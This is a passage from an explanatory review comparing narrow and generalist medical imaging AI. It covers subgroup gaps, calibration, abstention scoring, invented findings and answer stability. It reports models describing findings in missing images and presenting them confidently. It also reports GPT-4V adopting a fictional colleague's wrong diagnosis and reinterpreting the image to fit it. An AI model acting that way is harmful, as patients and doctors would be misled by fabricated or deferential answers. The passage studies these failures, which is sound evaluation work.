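When one group's scores are higher overall, a shared threshold catches more disease in that group but also raises more false alarms. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the classifiers raised a median of 28 false alarms per 100 films for White patients and 13 for Hispanic or Latino patients. They also caught 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. Separate thresholds might reduce the gap, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test them.

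The gap appeared with every pretrained network, and even with one whose parameters were random, so generalist pretraining doesn't seem to be its cause. A hospital could therefore expect some gap from either kind of model but would have to measure the size and direction itself. The study can't exclude modest differences in AUC. It also kept every pretrained network fixed, including the DenseNet-121, so it doesn't show whether a fully trained narrow tool would have smaller gaps, as Glocker and colleagues found. Outside imaging, however, *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) reports that a foundation model had smaller racial gaps than a narrow network when predicting heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart, although the narrow network was more accurate overall.

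Age differences are harder to correct with thresholds. In 64 of Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 classifiers, AUC itself differed significantly between age groups within hospitals. Sourget and colleagues also found gaps by age in their vision-language models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a narrow DenseNet-161 did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets. Age is therefore worth checking for both kinds of model.

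There is less evidence on models that answer questions in text. *LMOD+* (2025) found no consistent gaps by age or sex when multimodal models diagnosed eye disease, but most of the models weren't very accurate. A model that guesses will be about equally wrong for everyone, so small gaps are reassuring only if the model is accurate.

A more accurate version of a model doesn't necessarily have smaller performance gaps between patient groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted RAD-DINO to eight chest X-ray tasks in three ways. The most complex method was the most accurate on every task, but it widened the gaps on some tasks and narrowed them on others. The gaps also couldn't be predicted from how easily a classifier could identify a patient's race from the model's features, and the features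 that revealed race least clearly produced some of the largest gaps. Two products built on the same foundation model could therefore fail different groups of patients, so a hospital would need results by patient group for each product.

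## Whether confidence warns of an error

Some of the weaknesses described so far, such as missing small polyps or subtle lung nodules, are hard to act on. But if the model is less confident on those images, the hospital can send the model's least confident answers to a person.

### Calibration

Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use to compare neural networks. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. If there are *n* answers in total and *n_b* of them are in bin *b*, then

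ECE = sum over all bins of (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

In this invented example, a model has given 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 83.5% and it is right 75% of the time, a difference of only 8.5 points. The ECE is larger because it is calculated from the size of each gap, not its direction, so the model's underconfidence in the first bin doesn't cancel its overconfidence in the other two.

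### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence can be used to identify errors. A model that is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. A model can also have a poor ECE even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The model in the earlier example gives its right answers with 95% confidence and its wrong ones with 80%. If three-quarters of its answers are right, its ECE is about 0.24.

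The AUC can measure this ability if right and wrong answers take the place of diseased and disease-free cases, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 75% and 1 for the model with the poor ECE. A hospital needs a high AUC to choose which answers to check. It needs good calibration to treat the stated confidence as the probability that an answer is right, for instance when estimating how many errors remain among the answers nobody checks.

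Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number *T*:

probability of answer *i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / sum over all answers *j* of exp(*z_j* / *T*)

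A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. If the raw score for "fracture" is 3 higher than for "no fracture", the model gives "fracture" a probability of 95% when *T* is 1 and 82% when *T* is 2. Developers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled images.

Temperature scaling never changes a model's preferred answer, because the highest raw score remains the highest. For yes-or-no questions, it also keeps the cases in the same order by confidence, so the AUC stays the same. On these questions, it can bring the model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy, but it can't help a hospital find which answers are wrong.

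### Newer networks on photographs and scans

Early studies found that neural networks were overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar images. To test whether this still holds for newer designs, Hekler and colleagues compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand categories. The newer networks were generally underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older network, the Vision Transformer, was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

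The newer networks' underconfidence helped when the team degraded the photographs with blur, noise and artificial fog. Degrading an image usually lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so the older networks became even more overconfident. The newer networks' confidence and accuracy moved closer together because they had started with too little confidence.

Recalibration probably removed this safety margin. At the two most severe levels of degradation, temperature scaling worsened the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034. A hospital that recalibrates a model on familiar images could face the same problem if its images later change a lot.

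The results on medical images were different. Hekler and colleagues trained four types of network on each of four tasks, using 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 close-up photographs of skin and 109,309 retinal scans. Two of the network types were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, and two were transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four tasks. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as it had on everyday photographs, but helped less on the other three sets.

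When Hekler and colleagues degraded the skin images, every network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose along with its error rate. The newer networks lacked the protection they had shown on everyday photographs. The researchers suggest that this protection comes from extensive pretraining on similar images. If so, a foundation model pretrained on millions of medical scans might have it for medical images, but they didn't test one.

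The study compares network architectures, not narrow tools with generalist models. All the networks in the medical experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the team then trained each one for a single task. The study's findings about transformers don't show that generalist models are worse calibrated. Many generalist models are transformers, but the version of nnFoundation that did well at new hospitals is a convolutional network, and one of the narrow models in the bowel injury study is a transformer.

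### Asking a language model how sure it is

A model that writes text doesn't produce a single score as a classifier does, so researchers have to estimate its confidence in other ways. They can use its word probabilities if they have access to them, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state how confident it is. A stated confidence is just more text from the model, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that "90% sure" means right nine times out of ten.

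Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open general-purpose multimodal models on questions about radiology images. They asked each question 20 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy rose from 56% in the smallest model to 65% in the largest, while average confidence rose from 86% to 95%.

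Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and most ways of asking them to state their confidence worked no better than the simplest one. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider for open-ended questions than for questions with a fixed set of answers.

Recalibration with labelled examples worked much better. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to make the model's confidence more realistic. For three mid-sized models, it reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones.

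Recalibration did not change the AUC, because the curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. On questions with fixed answers, the stated confidence of one model, InternVL3-8B, had an AUC of 0.52 before and after, barely better than chance. A radiologist who checked its least confident answers would find only slightly more errors than by checking answers at random, however accurate the average confidence had become.

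A developer has to add new information to improve the ranking. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model's answers seem to depend on the image, based on how the answers change when someone alters the image. This raised the AUC by an average of 0.05 across the eight models, and by 0.10 for stated confidence on open-ended questions. These models are fairly small (at most 38 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

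### Training a model to doubt itself

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with a version of MedGemma that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The model writes a report and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Another language model compares the draft with the radiologist's original report and gives it a quality score *s* from 0 to 1. If *c* is the model's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model receives a reward proportional to

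*s* log *c* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *c*)

This reward is the penalty used to train a fracture detector, with the sign reversed. For any *s*, the reward is highest when *c* equals *s*, so exaggerating confidence does not increase it. The team applied the training only to the confidence ratings so that it would not change how the model wrote reports.

On new X-rays from the collection used for training, the ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106. On an external collection, it fell from 0.310 to 0.034. These are large improvements, but a confidence of 0.3 here is a prediction that the report will score 0.3 for quality, not a 30% chance that the report is correct. Reports in the first test scored only about 0.25 on average, so a model could have achieved a very low ECE there by giving every report a confidence of 0.25.

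Training raised the correlation between the model's confidence and the quality of its reports from 0.14 to 0.43 in the first test, so its confidence gives some indication of which reports are worse. For the external collection, Bani-Harouni and colleagues give the ECE but no measure of how well confidence ranked the reports by quality. They note that the model used a much broader range of confidence ratings there than before training, so it wasn't just repeating one number.

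A radiologist can't tell from a single rating for a whole report which sentence to check, so the team trained another version to rate each sentence. Its AUC for separating supported sentences from unsupported ones rose from 0.56 to 0.63, and its ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239. The table shows what happens if a hospital keeps only the sentences above a certain confidence.

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
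|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 64% |

More than a third of the sentences with the highest possible confidence rating, 10, had no support in the original report. Some of these may still be true, because radiologists leave out minor findings. But a radiologist couldn't safely skip checking the sentences rated 10, and there were only 53 of them. Deleting the less confident sentences would also remove many correct findings, so the team recommends flagging them for review instead.

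Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had three raters judge every sentence in 50 reports. When used to distinguish reports in which every sentence was acceptable from the rest, the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.49 before training and 0.61 after. The improvement therefore appears in human ratings as well as the automatic scorer's, although 50 reports is a small sample and 0.61 is still weak.

### Better calibration without better warnings

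Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, show how far calibration and ranking can diverge. They trained MedGemma to state its confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. They also made versions of each training question with a black image, with different wrong options, or with both. The model answered each version ten times, and the team trained it to state a confidence close to the share it got right. If blacking out the image made the model less accurate, its confidence was supposed to fall too.

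They trained the model on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested it on other questions from that collection, as well as on two other collections.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On the familiar type of question, calibration got slightly worse, but the model's confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On MedXpertQA, the hardest collection, where the model was right on only 23% of questions, the ECE fell by almost three-quarters while the AUC stayed at chance. The model had become less confident on these questions in general, but its confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

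For a hospital that wants to know which answers to check, the training succeeded on the first collection and failed on the third, although reading only the ECE column would lead to the opposite conclusion. The warnings were strong only on the kind of question used in training, which is discouraging because a hospital would most need them on unfamiliar cases, where the model makes more mistakes.

Medical training has a similar effect in a larger version of MedGemma. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Gemma 3, the general-purpose model from which Google built it. Both models answered 1,552 multiple-choice questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training. The team measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen option, not by a number written in its answer.

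Both models were badly overconfident. MedGemma's average confidence was 4.7 percentage points lower than Gemma's, which reduced its ECE by 0.026, but it was also 2.3 points less accurate. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both models (AUC about 0.80), so the medical training lowered the model's confidence without making it a better warning of error.

This was mostly a text exam. On 171 questions with an image, both models did about as well when the image was missing, so the result concerns medical knowledge more than reading scans. The study also compared two kinds of generalist model, with no narrow tool. But it shows that a hospital shouldn't assume that adapting a general-purpose model to medicine makes its confidence a better warning of error.

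High confidence in an answer also doesn't mean the reasoning behind it is sound. The team used another language model to compare some of the explanations with doctors' published comments. It judged that Gemma had rejected at least one wrong option for a bad reason in 13% of its correct answers, and MedGemma in 15%. The models were about as confident in these answers as in those with sound reasons. The judging model made some mistakes, so these percentages may be too high.

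### When declining to answer pays

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Whether it pays depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth *a*, a wrong one costs *b*, and abstaining is worth nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average by answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the Spanish exam, a right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so a candidate should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Gemma and MedGemma were right 39% and 37% of the time even on the tenth of answers in which they were least confident, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that the models could never raise their scores by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right one earned, which is more realistic for a serious diagnosis,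 a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90%. It would then matter a great deal whether the model could identify its doubtful answers.

*Radiology's Last Exam* 2.0, a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, seems to score its most confident answers by adding as many points for a right answer as it deducts for a wrong one, so the break-even point is 50%. The lab's first version measured only accuracy, which rose quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro was right on 51% of the cases in November 2025, two months after the best model had scored 30%. Gemini averaged 57% over three further runs with a setting that allows more reasoning.

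The second version also tests whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it has 200 cases, and models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 or reply "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000 points.

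A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points, while the highest-scoring of 16 general-purpose multimodal models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with a share of right answers close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a person, so a hospital that chose a model for its accuracy would not have chosen the one that was best at this.

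The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the models trained specifically for medicine answered nearly every case. They were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The research team says that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. For example, a model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 80 right earns 800 points and loses 1,200, for a total of −400. If it answered only those 80 cases, it would score 800 and beat every model in the test.

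### Does the scoring reward honest confidence?

A scoring system that penalises wrong answers can still encourage exaggeration. Suppose a model can choose any stake *k* up to 10 points, winning *k* if it is right and losing *k* if it is wrong. Its average score is then

*pk* − (1 − *p*)*k* = *k*(2*p* − 1)

If *p*, the model's chance of being right, is above one half, its average score is highest at the largest possible stake. A model with a 60% chance of being right would gain two points on average by claiming full confidence and only one by staking five points. If *p* is below one half, the best choice is "I don't know". A model would therefore never do best by choosing an intermediate confidence level, and could get the most points by claiming certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

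Whether this applies to *Radiology's Last Exam* 2.0 depends on how it scores lower confidence levels. The Decoder reports that a wrong answer given with high confidence loses as many points as a right one gains, but it doesn't list the points for the other levels. If a wrong cautious answer loses fewer points than a right one gains, cautious answers can still be worth giving. For instance, suppose a confident answer gains or loses 10 points, while a cautious one gains 6 or loses 2. A model would then do best by abstaining below a 25% chance of being right, answering cautiously between 25% and 67%, and answering confidently above that.

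Even if the scoring rewards exaggeration, it exposes models that guess confidently when they are probably wrong, which is the failure that matters most. It is less useful for showing whether 70% confidence means something different from 95%. A 50% break-even point is also far too lenient for many clinical decisions, so the model with the highest score may not be the safest one for a hospital to use without checking its answers.

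### Narrow tools that hand cases back

Narrow tools have no part in that benchmark, and none could attempt 200 cases covering many different diseases. A classifier can abstain much more simply, by handing a case to a person when its score is near the middle of the scale. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes chest X-ray classifiers that do this separately for each finding, so the software might report on the heart but leave a possible pneumonia to the radiologist. It abstains when the entropy of its score *p* exceeds a set limit:

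entropy = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 0.20 for a score of 0.95 or 0.05. Yesil reports that abstaining reduced classification errors by up to a third. The usefulness of that reduction depends on how many findings the classifier hands over, because handing over a third at random would also remove about a third of the errors. This method also can't catch confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a collapsed lung a score of 0.01, the entropy is very low and the software reports the lung as normal.

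Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes a similar system for breast screening, which tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of each mammogram is. Using it was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. Neither figure measures how well the system separates the AI's right readings from its wrong ones. About one in twenty of the women with a negative result had cancer, which implies that cancer was much more common in this group than in ordinary screening.

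These are research results, and it is unclear how many narrow tools on the market show a calibrated score or ever decline to answer. The fracture detector described at the start, for example, doesn't show its score, so a doctor can't tell a score just above the threshold from one near 1. Such a tool would give users less warning than a language model that answers "I don't know", even if the hidden score were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

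The hidden score may not warn of errors well either. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, the score's distance from the threshold predicted false reports only weakly, with an AUC usually below 0.7. For two of the general-purpose models that Byun and colleagues tested, the AUC of confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the type of question and how the team measured confidence. These figures come from different tasks and images, so they can't show which kind of model gives better warnings. A direct test would run a narrow tool and a generalist model on the same images, set aside the same share of each model's least confident results, and count the errors in the rest.

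## Invented findings and answers that change

A fracture detector that answers only yes or no can miss a fracture or report one that isn't there. A model that writes free text can also describe something that isn't in the image, place a real finding on the wrong side of the body, or reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason. Its answer may change when a doctor adds a note, rewords the question or asks again. The doctor can't tell which of these has happened from a confidence score, even a good one.

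### Findings that aren't in the image

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a study from University Hospital Aachen, counted the findings that models invented. Two radiologists chose 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images that clearly showed the diagnosis. The researchers gave each image twice to six general-purpose models and one medical vision-language model, LLaVA-Med, first asking only for the most likely diagnosis, then adding the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

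Radiologists found at least one invented finding in 74% of the 2,520 answers. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, at 52%, and Perplexity the highest, at 83%. In one example, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture in a normal spine. Mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body were much rarer, at 5%.

The invented findings were often hard to spot from the text. When ChatGPT-4o had the patient's details, 110 of its 180 answers contained an invented finding or a similar error. But the radiologists judged that in 169 of the 180, the findings described would fit the diagnosis given. So at least 99 answers (55%) combined such an error with a plausible description.

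A hospital could have predicted from these results that most answers would contain an invented finding, but not what that finding would be. All seven models are now old, and they got only 17% of the diagnoses right, so current models may well invent less.

### Descriptions of missing images

Models can also invent a whole image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays and brain scans. They sent the questions, with no image attached, to general-purpose models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt. The team calls such an answer a mirage.

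When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. When asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The team then asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, and did the same for a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. More answers named a disease than reported a normal result or refused. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The prompt encouraged this by stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis, but hospital software could easily send the same prompt after a failed upload. Ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived, so this failure is easier to prevent than to catch afterwards.

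### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four general-purpose models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They summarise each result as a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 44% of a set of microscopy questions without images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest scores.

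The ratio doesn't adjust for correct guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that was right 75% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even if it relied entirely on the images whenever it had them. The team's counts for Gemini 3 Pro also don't fit its claim that, in every test, images added less to a model's accuracy than the text alone provided. On the medical collection MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 38% of questions correctly without images and 78% with them, so the images added 40 percentage points.

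ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's practice questions, with the X-rays removed. On a private set of test questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A top score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can read an X-ray. But the other models may have reached their scores differently, since the small model had practised on questions with the same hidden patterns as the test.

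Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left out the image without saying so. Designers who use this method may therefore miss many questions that a model can answer from text alone. The team suspects that the model works differently when it assumes an image exists, though they did not examine its inner workings. The instruction to guess may also have made the model less thorough.

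The team proposes removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options. The lower score understates the model's ability to use images, because the remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without the image, and these are likely to be harder even for a model that uses the image.

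### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models ignore the images they are given. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a later study, points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. It compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. But the two answers could also match because the image supported the answer the model would have given anyway.

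A more direct test is to keep the question and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether an X-ray showed a certain finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In one version the new patient had the same label for the finding, so the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other the label was the opposite, so the correct answer changed.

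The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| Model | Kind | Same label | Opposite label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical vision-language | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | General-purpose | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Medical vision-language | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
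| Gemma 4 | General-purpose | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Classifier on RAD-DINO | Adapted foundation | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

Gemma's difference is based only on cases that count for both swaps. A perfect reader would score 0% in the first results column and 100% in the second. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, so it is useless even though its errors are completely predictable: it is wrong whenever the finding is absent. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed.

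The other four used the image, though they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. They didn't necessarily ignore the image in half of the cases. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that the difference in the last column equals Youden's index for the replacement X-rays, so a model that relied entirely on the image but read it badly would also have a low value. The test can identify a model that makes no use of the image, but it can't distinguish poor reading from reliance on the question.

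Accuracy alone would not have shown these differences. A version of MedGemma that received only the question text answered 55% of the questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral did with the X-rays. On the part of the test where every finding was present, it scored 92%, but answering "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases were right on 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

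The team also replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For the cat, Gemma 4 declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 questions, usually replying that there was no chest. The RAD-DINO classifier reported the finding in question 84% of the time for the cat and 77% for the noise. It can only answer yes or no, which limits the kinds of error it can make but also left it unable to reject the image. A narrow tool with yes-or-no output could have the same problem unless its maker adds a check on the input.

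Gemma also declined every question about a finding when it received no image, while Qwen3-VL answered and kept 64% of its correct answers. Whether a missing image leads to a mirage therefore depends on the model and probably on the type of question. Anyone can download these models, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

### Do medical models invent more?

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review from June 2026, reports that the median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical models. It concludes that hospitals shouldn't assume a medical model is the safer choice. Neither group consists of narrow tools.

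The figures come from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on medical reasoning and finding information. The review says the benchmark was Med-HALT, which *Med-HALT* (2023) describes as a test for large language models. Its tasks include recognising a nonsensical question, noticing that none of the offered answers is right, and giving the title of a research paper from its database number. None of these involves looking at a scan. The review acknowledges that Med-HALT leans towards language tasks, but the review's own title and advice to hospitals concern imaging.

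The comparison is small but fairly clear. Pairing each of seven models with each of four gives 28 comparisons, and the reported test statistic of 27 means that the general-purpose model did better in all but one. The corresponding p-value is 0.012. Elsewhere the review gives it as less than 0.001, which is impossible with so few models, because the p-value would have been about 0.006 even if the general-purpose models had done better in all 28.

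The two groups also differed in much more than medical training. The medical models described in the 2025 study include PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, text models built on Meta's LLaMA. The general-purpose models include newer systems from OpenAI and Google that reason at length before answering. A weak general-purpose model might have done as badly as the medical ones.

The review blames what it calls "overfitting-induced rigidity". On this view, training on a narrow range of medical text gives a model such strong expectations that they override the evidence in an unusual case. The 2025 study has a different explanation, which is that broad training gives the general-purpose models better reasoning. Two of its results fit this. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations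 to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge. (The review's abstract turns the first result into "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction", but the 86.4% is the share of comparisons that improved, not the size of the improvement.)

Neither explanation has had a proper test. Researchers would need to measure how often the same model invents findings on scans before and after medical training. The closest comparison in the Aachen study is between LLaVA and its medical relative LLaVA-Med. LLaVA-Med made errors of this kind in 74% of its answers, compared with 83% for LLaVA. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that medical training causes models to invent findings.

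### A wrong suggestion from a colleague

General-purpose models often receive text along with the image, such as the patient's symptoms or another doctor's opinion. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested how this text affects accuracy on 945 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. GPT-4V Turbo, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered 37% correctly with only the image, 48% with only the text and 63% with both.

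The team then took the 348 quizzes that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added misleading text. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's answer 68% of the time. A made-up patient history that pointed to a different disease reduced accuracy to 7%.

Accuracy started at 100% because of how the team chose the quizzes. The model sometimes switched between two answers when asked again, so its accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without the misleading text. But random switching can't explain why it gave the colleague's answer so often. The made-up history is a harsher test, because a patient's history is legitimate evidence and a false one might mislead a doctor too. Buckley and colleagues also report that the models rarely detected disagreements between the text and the image, and that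 OpenAI's model often reinterpreted the image to fit the suggested disease.

In the Aachen study, adding correct patient details raised the models' accuracy from 11% to 24% and reduced the share of answers with invented findings from 81% to 67%, although some right answers became wrong. The models often justified their diagnoses with the symptoms, without mentioning anything specific in the image.

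Clinical notes, whether misleading or helpful, can't affect a narrow tool that takes only the image. If a model reads both, a hospital needs to know how reliable its own notes are before it can forecast the error rate. A test set with carefully written histories could overstate how well the model would perform in a busy emergency department. Someone who knew that a note was wrong could predict the model's error quite well, but would have little need for the model's output.

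### The same X-ray, five times

The temperature *T* described in the section on confidence controls how randomly a model chooses its words. As *T* approaches 0, the most probable word almost always wins, which removes most of the variation. Users can't always choose this setting. Asadi and colleagues note that OpenAI's programming interface didn't allow a temperature of 0 for reasoning models such as GPT-5.

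Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the variation on hand X-rays from 65 adults with confirmed fractures. Four general-purpose models analysed each image five times with the same prompt. The team measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of runs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

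| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 64.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 0.33 |

If the team calculated kappa from whether each answer was right or wrong, two runs of Claude on the same X-ray would differ about 30% of the time, and two runs of Mistral about 6% of the time. Mistral was the most repeatable of the four models but the second least accurate.

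A doctor who asked Claude the same question five times would therefore often get conflicting answers and could treat that as a warning, but Mistral would usually repeat its mistake, which could look like confirmation. Every patient in the study had a fracture, so it can't show how often the models would report one in a healthy hand. The study also didn't test a narrow fracture detector on the same X-rays.

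### Stable totals and unstable answers

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* also checked repeatability. Three people separately gave each model the same 50 cases through its public website. Agreement between the three runs was substantial for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, moderate for Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and poor for Claude Opus 4.1.

These ratings are based on the models' scores, not their diagnoses. Each answer earned 1 point if right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong, so two completely different wrong diagnoses count as agreement. Because the models were wrong on most cases, their diagnoses may have varied much more than the ratings suggest.

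The poor rating for Claude Opus 4.1 has a different weakness, because the model may have failed very consistently. Its accuracy was only 1%, so nearly all its scores were 0. If one run gets a single case right and another gets none, they agree on 49 of the 50 cases, or 98%. But the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so kappa is 0.

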